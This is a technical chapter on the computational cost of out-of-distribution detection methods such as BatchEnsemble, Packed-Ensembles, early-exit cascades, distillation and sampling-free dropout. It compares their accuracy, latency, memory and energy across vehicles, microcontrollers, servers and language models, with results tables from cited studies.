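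A layer with m inputs and n outputs needs mn + M(m + n) weights instead of Mmn. For a 512 by 512 layer with four members, the vectors add 4,096 weights to the 262,144 in W, or 1.6%. Each member still has to multiply its own rescaled input by W, so k remains about M. Wen and colleagues describe the additional computation as almost nothing because they put the M copies of each input into one batch, but this is true only of the waiting time, and only when the processor has spare capacity.

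Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) found in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* that BatchEnsemble detected OOD images no better than a single network. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and tested them on images of house numbers, using four members or passes and the softmax score to detect OOD images.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Mutual information on OOD pictures | Weights (millions) | Training time |
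|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 89.3 | 31.8 | – | 11.17 | 15 min |
| MC dropout | 88.4 | 32.4 | 0.122 | 11.17 | 18 min |
| BatchEnsemble | 88.8 | 29.7 | 0.010 | 11.22 | 61 min |
| Deep ensemble | 92.4 | 19.9 | 0.277 | 44.71 | 75 min |

BatchEnsemble used a quarter of the ensemble's memory but kept none of its gain in AUROC. It also took four times as long to train as one network, because Zamyatin and colleagues trained every member on every picture. The mutual information was low, which indicates that the members gave nearly identical predictions. In a smaller test on handwritten digits, the members' weights also pointed in almost the same direction.

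A variant that rescales the convolution kernels reached an AUROC of 91.1%, close to the deep ensemble's, but its classification accuracy was 93.1%, one point below the single network's. With five training runs per method, the uncertainty on these AUROCs is one to two points, so the variant's advantage over a single network could be due to chance.

Wen and colleagues had found BatchEnsemble competitive with deep ensembles, but they used wider networks and trained for 250 to 375 rounds instead of 75. Zamyatin and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to these differences. The kind of data may also matter. Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* that BatchEnsemble matches deep ensembles on tabular and time-series data.

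In one test, the study left houses with extreme values of two features out of the training data, then had the models predict their prices. The part of the predictive variance due to disagreement between members rose from 0.001 on familiar houses to 0.073 on the withheld ones with BatchEnsemble, and from 0.001 to 0.386 with a deep ensemble. The study did not test whether the methods detect OOD images.

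### MIMO and Packed-Ensembles

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) runs several ensemble members in a single forward pass. In *Training independent subnetworks for robust prediction*, Havasi, Jenatton and colleagues (2020) changed only the first and last layers of a network. During training, the first layer receives M different pictures at once, and each of M output layers must classify one of them. Features of the other pictures don't help with that task, so separate subnetworks form inside the shared layers. At run time, the system supplies M copies of the same picture and averages the M predictions.

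For a WRN-28-10, this adds about 0.03% to the weights and 0.02% to the arithmetic, so k stays at about 1. The subnetworks share the network's capacity, so each becomes less accurate as M grows. Havasi and colleagues point to studies in which pruning removed 70–80% of a network's connections without reducing its accuracy, which suggests room for three or four members. They found that the members were about as diverse as independently trained networks.

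Packed-Ensembles divide the channels explicitly. In Laurent, Lafage and colleagues (2022), *Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation*, each member is a narrower network with its own channels, and grouped convolutions, which connect each group of output channels to only one group of input channels, run all members in one pass. A width factor α partly restores the lost width, and developers can divide each member's channels again into γ subgroups. A layer with C_in input channels, C_out output channels and kernels of s by s pixels then has

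$$M \cdot \frac{\alpha C_{\text{in}}}{M} \cdot \frac{\alpha C_{\text{out}}}{M} \cdot \frac{s^2}{\gamma} = \frac{\alpha^2}{M\gamma} \, C_{\text{in}} C_{\text{out}} s^2$$

weights, and the arithmetic changes by the same factor. With M = 4, α = 2 and γ = 1, the factor is 1, so four members take as much memory and arithmetic as one ordinary network.

One layer of a four-member ensemble, a 3-by-3 convolution with 256 input and 256 output channels, shows how the sharing methods differ.

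| Method | Weights in the layer | Arithmetic relative to one network |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 589,824 | 1 |
| Deep ensemble | 2,359,296 | 4 |
| Sub-ensemble, layer in the trunk | 589,824 | 1 |
| Sub-ensemble, layer in the heads | 2,359,296 | 4 |
| BatchEnsemble | 591,872 | About 4 |
| MIMO | 589,824 | 1 |
| Packed-Ensemble, α = 2, γ = 1 | 589,824 | 1 |
| Packed-Ensemble, α = 2, γ = 2 | 294,912 | 0.5 |

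Laurent and colleagues compared the methods on two CIFAR datasets, using images of house numbers as OOD data and softmax as the detection score. They included Masksembles, a relative of MC dropout that uses a few fixed masks instead of random ones. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over five runs, and k for ResNet-50. All ensembles have four members.

| Method | k | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 |
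|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 89.7 | 91.9 | 79.5 | 77.9 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4.0 | 87.8 | 91.3 | 75.4 | 74.6 |
| Masksembles | 4.0 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
| MIMO | 1.0 | 90.2 | 90.8 | 80.7 | 76.9 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 0.8 | 91.3 | 95.2 | 79.8 | 81.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.0 | 91.3 | 94.7 | 82.4 | 80.8 |

With ResNet-50, the Packed-Ensemble does slightly better than the deep ensemble on both datasets, with a fifth of the arithmetic. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, it achieves only a tenth of the deep ensemble's gain over a single network, probably because its narrow members have too little capacity for 100 classes. Methods with equal AUROCs can still differ in FPR95. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, FPR95 was 23.2% for the Packed-Ensemble, 18.0% for the deep ensemble and 33.8% for a single network. MIMO gains about a point over a single network with ResNet-18 but loses about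 a point with ResNet-50, so its members' diversity did not reliably improve detection.

Results on ImageNet are less favourable to Packed-Ensembles. To keep the members accurate, Laurent and colleagues raised α to 3 for ResNet-50, which raised k to 2.3. The Packed-Ensemble's AUROC on textures was 88.2%, compared with 83.4% for a deep ensemble and 80.9% for a single network. But they scored the single network by its softmax probability and both ensembles by mutual information, which worked poorly for deep ensembles in the tests described in the previous chapter. The comparison does not show how a deep ensemble would have done with the averaged energy score.

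### Running extra members only near the threshold

A detector only has to decide whether a score is above or below the threshold. If the first ensemble member's score is far from the threshold, the other members are unlikely to change the decision. Xia and Bouganis (2023), in *Window-Based Early-Exit Cascades for Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore run more members only when the first score falls inside a window around the threshold.

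Suppose the threshold is 0.70 and the window runs from 0.60 to 0.80. After one pass, the detector accepts a picture that scores 0.95 and flags one that scores 0.20. A picture that scores 0.72 goes to a second network. If that network gives it 0.50, the mean is 0.61 and the detector flags it.

Earlier cascades, built to improve classification accuracy, sent every low-confidence input to the next stage. For detection, this wastes forward passes on inputs that the system will flag anyway.

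With M equal members, every input needs the first pass, and a share p of the inputs also needs the other M − 1. The average cost is

$$k = 1 + p(M - 1).$$

If an ensemble of M = 5 networks runs the first on every input and the other four only on the fraction p = 0.2 whose first score falls inside a chosen window, the average number of passes per input, k, is 1.8 instead of 5. Running the networks one at a time lets the system stop sooner. If 20% of inputs reach the second network, 10% the third, 5% the fourth and 2% the fifth, k is 1.37. MC dropout can use the same method by scoring an ordinary pass first and sampling only when that score falls inside the window. With 20 full passes and p = 0.2, k is 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.

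Xia and Bouganis compared such a cascade of two ResNet-50s with the full two-model ensemble on ImageNet. They measured throughput on an Nvidia V100 in batches of 256, and latency on an Intel Xeon E5-2698 v4 with one picture at a time. The table gives coverage, the share of pictures answered, at an error rate of 5%.

| System | Multiply-adds per picture (billions) | Coverage at 5% error | Pictures per second, GPU | Latency, CPU |
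|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 4.09 | 54.2% | 826 | 39.7 ms |
| Two networks | 8.18 | 57.5% | 439 | 84.2 ms |
| Cascade of two | 4.91 | 57.0% | 687 | 50.6 ms |
| Packed-Ensemble of four | 9.29 | 53.7% | 335 | 67.6 ms |

The cascade gives 85% of the second network's benefit and uses 20% more arithmetic, which is the increase the formula gives for p = 0.2. The measured slowdown is close to that figure, with throughput down 17% and average latency up 27%. The Packed-Ensemble used more arithmetic than two full networks and answered slightly fewer pictures than a single network.

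Cascades also compared well with larger single networks. EfficientNet is a family of image classifiers numbered by size from B0 upwards. A cascade of two EfficientNet-B2s reached about the same coverage at 5% error as one EfficientNet-B4, using less than 30% of the multiply-adds.

These figures concern the classifier's own mistakes. For OOD detection, Xia and Bouganis used the averaged energy score, with iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as OOD data. Adding a second member to the ensemble reliably reduced the share of OOD pictures accepted, but using a larger single network sometimes did not, notably with EfficientNets on iNaturalist. The cascades were competitive in most tests but slower than expected in some, because more OOD than ID pictures fell inside the window.

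The slowdown follows from the definition of p. If a share π of the inputs is OOD, then

$$p = (1 - \pi)\, p_{\text{ID}} + \pi \, p_{\text{OOD}},$$

where p_ID and p_OOD are the shares of each kind inside the window. Suppose they are 20% and 60%. When 1% of inputs are OOD, p is 0.204 and an ensemble of five has k = 1.8. When half are OOD, p is 0.4 and k is 2.6. Xia and Bouganis suggest moving the edges of the window to hold a fixed share of recent inputs, which needs no labels. In their tests, this restored the saving, and the adjusted cascades matched or beat the single networks in every case.

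For an input inside the window, k still equals M, and the members run in sequence unless the system starts them all at once. A robot that must act within 50 milliseconds therefore has to allow time for the full ensemble on every picture. A cascade also does not reduce training or the memory needed for weights. It improves the ranking of inputs only near the chosen threshold, so AUROC understates its value, and a developer who moves the threshold must also move the window. Pictures outside the window keep the first network's label, so the system loses most of the ensemble's improvement in overall classification accuracy.

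### Distilling an ensemble into one network

Distillation trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's output. If p̄ is the ensemble's mean prediction for a training picture and q is the student's, the student minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{C} \bar{p}_i \log q_i.$$

Only the student remains at run time, so k, memory and latency are the same as for a single network. Training takes more compute, because the developer trains M networks and then the student.

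The mean doesn't show how much the members disagree, so an ordinary student would learn the same target for Pictures A and B in the chapter on MC dropout. Ensemble distribution distillation (EnD²) instead trains the student to output a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities, with one positive parameter per class. Parameters of (70, 30) and (0.7, 0.3) both give a mean of 0.70 for the first class, but the first pair describes members whose predictions are all close to 0.70, and the second describes members whose predictions are mostly near 0 or 1.

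It is harder for the student to learn how the ensemble behaves on inputs unlike the training data. In the tests by Zamyatin and colleagues, the deep ensemble's mutual information, which measures disagreement between its members, was 0.037 on ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures and 0.277 on house numbers. A student trained only on CIFAR-10 pictures gets mostly examples of agreement and has to extrapolate to inputs where the members disagree. The developer can add unrelated pictures to the distillation data without labelling them, but the student may still fail on inputs unlike any of them. Failing to reproduce disagreement does less damage if the detector uses entropy or energy, which did better than mutual information in the ResNet-50 ensembles.

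A network can also learn to output such a distribution without a teacher. *Courtroom Analogy* (2026) describes MoDEX, which combines one expert per class within a single network, and compares it with an ensemble of five on CIFAR-10. MoDEX was better than the ensemble at detecting house numbers, with a score of 91.6 against 84.8, and detected CIFAR-100 pictures about equally well, with 89.3 against 89.2. The ensemble was slightly better at finding misclassified pictures. This is good evidence that one pass can match five on small pictures, but the comparison did not include distillation or ImageNet-sized data.

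### Calculating dropout variance without sampling

MC dropout estimates the mean and variance of the outputs from random passes, but for one linear layer a program can calculate both exactly. With weights w_j, inputs h_j and keep probability ρ, the output has

$$\text{mean} = \sum_j w_j h_j, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho} \sum_j w_j^2 h_j^2.$$

For inputs (2, 1), weights (1, −1) and ρ = 0.5, the formulas give a mean of 1 and a variance of 5. The four possible masks produce outputs of 0, 4, −2 and 2, which have exactly that mean and variance.

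Sampling-free dropout carries a mean and a variance for every unit through the remaining layers. Each later linear layer needs one multiplication by its weights for the means and one by the squared weights for the variances, and standard formulas for a bell curve handle the ReLUs. The layers after the first dropout layer therefore take about twice their normal arithmetic:

$$k \approx 1 + f.$$

For dropout throughout the network, k is about 2, compared with 20 for 20 sampled passes. The method needs only one forward pass and no change to training, but it roughly doubles temporary memory and requires software that supports the variance calculation in every layer.

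The calculation is no longer exact after several layers, because it treats units as independent. Suppose two units both copy the same randomly dropped unit, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, so its variance should be zero, but the approximation adds the two units' variances. Tracking the covariance between every pair of units would fix this, but the number of covariances grows with the square of the layer's width.

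At best, sampling-free dropout would reproduce MC dropout with unlimited passes, and MC dropout improved little, if at all, on the softmax baseline in most of the earlier image tests. Sampling-free dropout is most useful in regression, where the developer wants the variance itself.

### Networks that preserve distances

A detector that relies on a network's features fails when the network maps an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one. DUQ, SNGP and DDU, three methods from 2020 and 2021, train the network so that different inputs get different features, then measure how far a new input lies from the training data.

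DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax with a centre e_c for each class. A class-specific matrix V_c turns the features h into n numbers, and the score falls with their distance from the centre:

$$S_{\text{DUQ}}(x) = \max_c \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert V_c h - e_c \rVert^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right).$$

During training, a penalty on the gradient with respect to the input keeps the output sensitive to changes in the picture. The penalty needs an extra backward pass in training but none at run time.

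SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) limits how much each layer can stretch distances. If the correction F in a residual block stretches them by a factor of at most c, with c below 1, then

$$(1-c)\lVert x - x' \rVert \le \lVert x + F(x) - x' - F(x') \rVert \le (1+c)\lVert x - x' \rVert.$$

The left side prevents the block from merging two different inputs, but this guarantee weakens as blocks are added. With c = 0.5 and the 12 blocks of a WRN-28-10, it ensures only that at least 0.02% of the original distance remains.

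SNGP's last layer approximates a Gaussian process, whose variance v grows with distance from the training data. SNGP divides the logits by √(1 + πv/8) before the softmax. For logits of (6, 1, 0), a variance of 20 lowers the top probability from 0.99 to 0.76. If the layer uses 1,024 random features, computing the variance takes about a million multiply-adds, under 0.03% of a ResNet-50 forward pass.

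DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the ordinary softmax for classification and uses the same limit on stretching. After training, the developer fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class, and the detector scores a picture by the density of its features under the mixture of these Gaussians. This resembles Mahalanobis distance, except that each class has its own covariance matrix.

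The separate covariance matrices add little computation for ten classes. With the 512 features of a ResNet-18, they take 2.6 million multiply-adds, or 0.5% of a forward pass. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, they take 4.2 billion multiply-adds, which raises k to about 2, and they occupy 16.8 gigabytes of memory. The shortcut that reduced the computation in MDS++ does not apply, because it relies on one matrix for all classes. ImageNet also has only about 1,280 training pictures per class, too few to determine a covariance matrix of that size without further assumptions.

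The strongest evidence for these methods comes from small images. In results its developers reported in 2020, SNGP was competitive with deep ensembles at detection while running only one network. The main reason for doubt is that several feature distances gave weak results on near-OOD and corrupted ImageNet images, as described in the chapter on one-pass detectors. Those tests used ordinary networks, so distance-preserving training may still improve the results.

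### Batching and low precision

Small networks gain the most from running together. *TabPack* (2026) compares three ways of running many small networks for tabular data on one Nvidia A100. Each network has three layers of 384 units, so a single one leaves most of the GPU idle. Stacking the weights of 64 networks into larger arrays and running them as one network gave far higher throughput than running them one after another or in separate processes. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), on outlier detection in tables, finds that latency grows more slowly than the number of ensemble members because the members can share batches.

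Laurent and colleagues measured how numerical precision affects the run time of image networks. They ran ResNet-50s for CIFAR-100 on an Nvidia RTX 3090, first with 32 bits per number and then with 16. All ensembles had four members.

| Method | k | Pictures per second, 32-bit | Pictures per second, 16-bit | Slowdown against one network, 32-bit | Slowdown, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 3,709 | 5,718 | 1 | 1 |
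| MIMO | 1.0 | 3,574 | 5,649 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Packed-Ensemble | 0.8 | 1,501 | 3,440 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| BatchEnsemble | 4.0 | 1,809 | 1,916 | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 4.0 | 1,001 | 1,609 | 3.7 | 3.6 |

The Packed-Ensemble does less arithmetic than a single network but takes 2.5 times as long to run at 32-bit precision. Laurent and colleagues attribute this to its grouped convolutions, whose speed depends on moving data rather than on arithmetic. Switching to 16 bits speeds these up more than it does ordinary convolutions. Each training round took the Packed-Ensemble 175 seconds at 32 bits, compared with 145 for four separate networks, but 52 seconds at 16 bits, compared with 85.

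Low precision does not change k, and it speeds up the single network too. Running four 16-bit networks instead of one 32-bit network cuts throughput by a factor of 2.3, but the factor is 3.6 if the single network also runs at 16 bits. The more lasting benefit is in memory, since five networks with 8-bit weights take up only 1.25 times the space of one 32-bit network. Laurent and colleagues found that results were equally good at 16 bits. Coarser rounding can change the scores, so the developer should test detection again and reset the threshold.

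### Accelerators and microcontrollers

A dropped unit needs no arithmetic, but a GPU usually multiplies by its zero anyway because it processes weights in regular blocks. An accelerator designed for MC dropout can skip these multiplications. In a fully connected layer with dropout on both sides, a multiplication is needed only if its input and output units are both kept. If each unit is kept with probability ρ, the share of multiplications needed is ρ². At ρ = 0.5, this is a quarter, so 20 passes need as many multiplications as five full passes. At ρ = 0.9, it is 81%, so 20 passes still need as many as about 16 full passes.

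At high ρ, it helps more to reuse the previous pass. The first layer after dropout can update its old output instead of starting again:

$$Wh'_t = Wh'_{t-1} + W(h'_t - h'_{t-1}).$$

Only inputs whose masks differ between the two passes need new multiplications. Their expected share is 2ρ(1 − ρ), or 18% at ρ = 0.9. The trick works only for that layer, because nearly all later activations change from pass to pass. Neither method changes the predictions, apart from rounding. Fixed masks, as in Masksembles, also let the designer plan in advance which work to skip, and they don't require generating random numbers.

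Microcontrollers, the small processors in sensors and household devices, have little parallel hardware, so batching saves little time and latency grows nearly in proportion to the number of forward passes. Suppose a microcontroller has one megabyte for weights and runs a 300-kilobyte network in 100 milliseconds. An ensemble of five such networks would need 1.5 megabytes, which is too much to fit. MC dropout stores only one network, but 20 full passes would take two seconds.

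A sub-ensemble could meet both limits. If each head uses 40 kilobytes and accounts for 10% of the arithmetic, five heads and a trunk need 460 kilobytes and 140 milliseconds. Running the four extra heads only for the 20% of inputs near the threshold lowers the average to 108 milliseconds, though any given input could still take 140.

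## When the added run time is affordable in deployment

The same number of extra passes can be impossible to run in one system and hardly matter in another. In a vehicle or an aircraft, the limit is usually the detector's worst-case run time. On a battery-powered sensor it is memory and energy, and on a server it is the cost per query. Hardly any of these limits apply to a hospital that checks an archive overnight.

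### Deadlines in vehicles

A real-time system has to finish processing one input before the next arrives. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checked 60 safety rules on board an autonomous vehicle, using a Raspberry Pi 4, a $55 computer. The monitor is not an OOD detector, but it had the same kind of deadline, 11.76 milliseconds per round of checks. Over two hours of driving, a round took 9.57 milliseconds on average and 10.71 at the 99th percentile, and none missed the deadline.

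Two hours contain about 612,000 rounds at that rate, so about 6,000 took longer than 10.71 milliseconds. A detector that added 1.1 milliseconds to every round would have made all of those rounds miss the deadline, even though the average round time would still have been more than a millisecond below it.

Some deployments give a monitor more time. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for a driving model that produces a new plan every 100 milliseconds. Language models that wrote out a judgement of each plan were too slow, mainly because they generate text one token at a time. But consecutive plans overlap for several seconds, so the monitor may not need to check every one.

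Another option is a monitor that never reruns the main network. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes one that tracks the errors of a network predicting where other road users will go. Each step takes constant time regardless of the network's depth, and the monitor detected changes 15–35% sooner than the strongest comparable method. It suits tasks where the true answer arrives soon after the prediction, which is rare in image classification.

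*Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears* (2026), a study of emergency braking with on-board and remote computing, points out that the moment of first detection depends on the model's accuracy and threshold as well as its run time. Suppose an ensemble takes 40 milliseconds longer than a single network but, in video at 30 frames per second, recognises an obstacle two frames earlier. The brakes then engage 27 milliseconds sooner. If both systems recognise the obstacle in the same frame, the ensemble brakes 40 milliseconds later, and a car at 20 metres per second travels another 0.8 metres in that time.

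### A camera at 30 frames per second

Suppose a camera takes 30 pictures per second, which leaves 33 milliseconds for each, and the classifier's forward pass takes 10 milliseconds. The range for ODIN uses the slowdowns of 2.4 to 5.9 from the chapter on input pre-processing.

| Detector | Time per picture | Within 33 ms? |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | About 10 ms | Yes |
| ODIN | 24–59 ms | Only near the low end |
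| MC dropout, 20 passes through the last 10% of the network | 29 ms | Yes, with 4 ms to spare |
| Ensemble of five, run in sequence | 50 ms | No |
| MC dropout, 20 full passes | 200 ms | No |

ODIN's slowdown was lowest for a large network with batches of 128 pictures and highest for a small network with one picture at a time. A camera delivers one picture at a time, so a developer would need to measure the run time before relying on 24 milliseconds. A cascade that runs the other four ensemble members on only a fifth of the pictures averages 18 milliseconds per picture, but those pictures still take 50 milliseconds each.

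An ensemble that takes 50 milliseconds per picture falls further behind with every frame. The camera takes 60 pictures in two seconds, but the ensemble needs three seconds to process them, so its answer for the last one arrives a second late. The developer can avoid this backlog by running the detector on only some of the pictures. Running the classifier on every frame leaves 23 of each 33 milliseconds free. The four extra ensemble passes then fit into the free time of two frames, while 20 full dropout passes need nine frames, or 0.3 seconds. That delay may be short enough for detecting fog or a dirty lens, but a car at 20 metres per second travels six metres in that time.

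Running the passes as one batch can bring the ensemble or MC dropout under 33 milliseconds if the processor has idle capacity, but it does not speed up ODIN or change k. A car's processor may have little idle capacity while it also runs lane detection and route planning.

Batching several frames raises throughput but delays processing of the first frame until the last one arrives. With eight frames from one camera, that delay is 233 milliseconds before any computation starts. A vehicle with eight synchronised cameras can batch one frame from each without this delay.

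### What safety assurance requires of a detector

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review detectors from the viewpoint of engineers who must show that a system is acceptably safe. They ask for guarantees on worst-case execution time, an upper limit that holds for every input and operating condition. An average run time does not meet this requirement, and neither does a test drive in which every answer arrives on time, because a slower case may still occur. They found that very few papers report run times, and even fewer consider the worst case.

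According to the review, MC dropout and ensembles are insufficient for most safety-critical uses at run time, but suitable for verification before deployment and for systems with a low safety integrity level (a rating of how dependable a safety function must be). The review cites earlier work for this judgement and has no measurements of its own, so it is weaker evidence than a test on a particular system.

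Hodge and colleagues also warn against treating a high detection score as proof of safety. A monitor that is right 99% of the time still makes 18 mistakes a minute at 30 frames per second. They argue that missing few OOD inputs can matter more than achieving a high AUROC, but that too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this trade-off for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They used three monitors in series:

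1. The first checks whether the aircraft's position and angles lie within the range for which its designers intended the system.
2. The second compares the picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with the training pictures.
3. The third compares the network's internal features with those from correct detections.

The first two run before the network and need no forward pass. The third uses the forward pass the system runs anyway. The table gives the results on 2,212 synthetic test pictures as a rate per 1,000.

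| Monitors | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Network features only | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reject 408 pictures and catch about half of the network's errors. Rejecting 408 pictures at random would catch about 82 errors, only 15 fewer. The feature monitor alone rejects about a quarter as many pictures, and the error rate among the pictures it accepts is nearly the same. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitored system is not available often enough for safety-critical deployment.

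The second monitor was more useful on corrupted pictures. With the strongest random noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures, and the second monitor rejected every picture while the feature monitor rejected only 13%. Simple image statistics can therefore catch severe corruption before the system runs any slower detector. They are less useful for mild corruption. With light fog, the second monitor wrongly rejected 31% of all pictures and caught only about a third of the errors.

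Dario and colleagues classify ODIN, MC dropout, ensembles and the softmax baseline as monitors of the network's errors, because their scores depend on the network and not only on the input. They did not test the first three, but they argue that developers should evaluate such monitors by how well they catch the network's wrong answers. By that measure, a detector gets no credit for rejecting an unfamiliar picture that the network handles correctly.

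### Memory and energy on small devices

An ensemble can be too large to fit on a microcontroller, regardless of its speed. In *SNAP-UQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) compiled CIFAR-10 classifiers for two microcontrollers. The plain network fitted on the smaller one, using 180 kilobytes of permanent storage and 92 kilobytes of working memory, but a deep ensemble and an ensemble with extra outputs at intermediate layers did not.

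The timings are harder to interpret than the memory result, and so less useful, because the compiled programs probably differed in more than the detector. On the larger microcontroller, the deep ensemble took only 1.3 times as long as the plain network, much less than several full-sized members should take. The paper's own detector ran faster than the plain network, even though it adds computation.

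MC dropout stores only one set of weights, but each pass still takes time and energy. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the method often needs more samples than methods with more elaborate training, and that its run-time overhead can be significant.

*Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints* (Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed figures for a wearable heart monitor. Its classifier assigns each ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to known groups of diseases. The four authors, two of whom work for NXP, measured single passes on an NXP microcontroller, with and without its built-in neural accelerator, and multiplied the results by the number of passes.

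The table shows an ensemble of ten and MC dropout with 30 passes. The narrow classifier has a quarter as many channels per layer as the full one. Some entries were calculated from the paper's figures by scaling the time or energy of a single pass.

| Classifier and processor | Ensemble, time | MC dropout, time | Ensemble, energy | MC dropout, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, main processor | 1.8 s | 5.4 s | 18 mJ | 53 mJ |
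| Full, main processor | 20 s | 61 s | 184 mJ | 551 mJ |
| Full, accelerator | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | 15 mJ | 44 mJ |

A new recording arrives every ten seconds. On the main processor, each pass through the full classifier takes about two seconds, so neither method can keep up. With the accelerator, the methods still need 10 and 30 passes per recording, but each pass takes a tenth of a second, which makes both fast enough.

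Energy use can still rule them out. Ibrahim and colleagues cite an ECG patch that consumes one milliwatt in total, or 10 millijoules every ten seconds. MC dropout with the narrow classifier would use five times that on the main processor, excluding the sensor and radio. With the accelerator, the same 30 passes take 3.9 millijoules.

As an alternative, Ibrahim and colleagues put a small separate network in front of the classifier. This network, called Deep SVDD, maps familiar recordings close to a fixed point and scores a new one by its squared distance from that point. The classifier then runs only on the recordings that the filter accepts. If the filter takes ρ times the energy of a classifier pass and rejects a share a of the recordings, the relative cost is

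$$k = \rho + 1 - a.$$

A filter can therefore bring k below 1. With the full classifier on the main processor, k calculated from the energy figures ranged from 0.69 to 1.09, depending on which disease group the researchers had withheld from training. With the narrow classifier, k ranged from 1.1 to 4.0, because each pass uses so little energy that skipping it saves little. A rejected recording also still needs attention, and sending it to a clinic by radio could use more energy than the filter saves.

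The filter detected unfamiliar diseases about as well as the repeated passes. With a limit of 10 millijoules per recording on the main processor, its average AUROC over the four disease groups was 71.8%, compared with 69.0% for ensembles, and no version of MC dropout met the limit. With the accelerator and the same limit, MC dropout reached 70.3% and the filter 70.0%. Ibrahim and colleagues chose the best settings on the test data, which inflates the results for all three methods. They also left out the softmax baseline and other single-pass scores, so the study does not show that any of the methods justified its extra energy use compared with k = 1.

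ODIN's main advantage on small devices is that it stores only one network. *Online Continual Learning in Edge-Cloud Applications* (Davalas, Michail and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose new training data. A device in a car or on a farm stores the pictures that ODIN flags, an expert labels them later, and a server retrains the network. Davalas and colleagues judge ODIN's overhead "more manageable" for the small networks typical of such devices, but find that the method scales less well to large ones.

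This judgement is based on the operations involved, a forward pass and a gradient, and not on timings. The relative slowdown is no smaller for smaller networks, since k is about 3 for small and large networks alike, and the highest measured slowdown came from the smallest network. The judgement is more plausible for absolute time, because three times a few milliseconds may still be short. This application also tolerates delay, because a late score only means that the device stores the picture a little later.

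### Servers and offline review

A server can usually add processors to meet demand, so extra passes mostly cost money. Suppose a GPU rents for 2 dollars an hour and runs at the speeds Xia and Bouganis measured on an Nvidia V100. Classifying a million pictures then costs 0.67 dollars with one ResNet-50, 1.27 dollars with two and 0.81 dollars with a cascade of two. Twenty full dropout passes would cost about 13.50 dollars. For a service that handles a million pictures a day, the 19 additional passes would cost about 4,700 dollars a year, less than many companies pay one engineer for a month or two. For a service that handles a billion a day, they would cost about 4.7 million dollars a year.

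Offline review also has no deadline. Even the NXP microcontroller, using its accelerator, could run the ten-member ensemble on all 21,799 recordings in PTB-XL, the public archive that supplied the heart recordings, in about six hours. On the V100, a million X-rays would take 20 minutes with one ResNet-50 and less than seven hours with 20 full dropout passes, excluding file loading. The ensemble needs memory for only one member at a time, because the program can run each member over the whole archive and save its scores before loading the next.

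Such a review is limited by the time people need to examine the flagged pictures. If the detector flags 5% of a million X-rays and a radiologist spends a minute on each, the work takes 833 hours. A detector that flags a tenth fewer pictures without missing more saves 83 hours. But running a slower method overnight helps only if it is more accurate than the baseline. In the medical tests by Gutbrod and colleagues, MC dropout before the last layer did no better than the softmax baseline.

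### Repeated generation in language models

Each additional sample from a language model requires generating another whole answer. Semantic entropy, a method for detecting false statements, draws several answers to the same question, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) gives 5 or 10 as the typical number of samples. With ten samples of 200 tokens, the system generates 2,000 tokens beyond the original answer, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 runs of the second model. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of such detectors, uses stored samples, but a deployed system has to generate new ones for each question. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations during generation, needs much less computation.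 *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares probes with semantic entropy. A linear probe on 4,096 activations takes 4,096 multiply-adds per token, against roughly eight billion for a model with eight billion parameters, and it can flag a likely false statement before the answer is complete. These methods detect false statements rather than unfamiliar inputs, so only the comparison of their computation applies to OOD detection.

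### When extra passes pay for themselves

Where money is the limit, a developer can compare the price of the extra passes with the losses they prevent. Let r be the share of inputs that are OOD, L the average loss when the detector misses one, and c the cost of one forward pass. Let d be the fall in the fraction of OOD inputs missed, with the threshold set to accept the same share of ID inputs before and after. The extra passes pay for themselves if

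$$r \, d \, L > (k - 1)\, c.$$

This rule is simple arithmetic and does not come from a published study. Suppose r = 0.001, d = 0.05, k = 5 and c = 0.0001 dollars. A million inputs include 1,000 OOD inputs, and the better detector catches 50 more of them. The four million extra passes cost 400 dollars, or 8 dollars per additional catch, so L must exceed 8 dollars. With the rented GPU above, a pass costs only 0.00000067 dollars, and L must exceed only about 5 cents.

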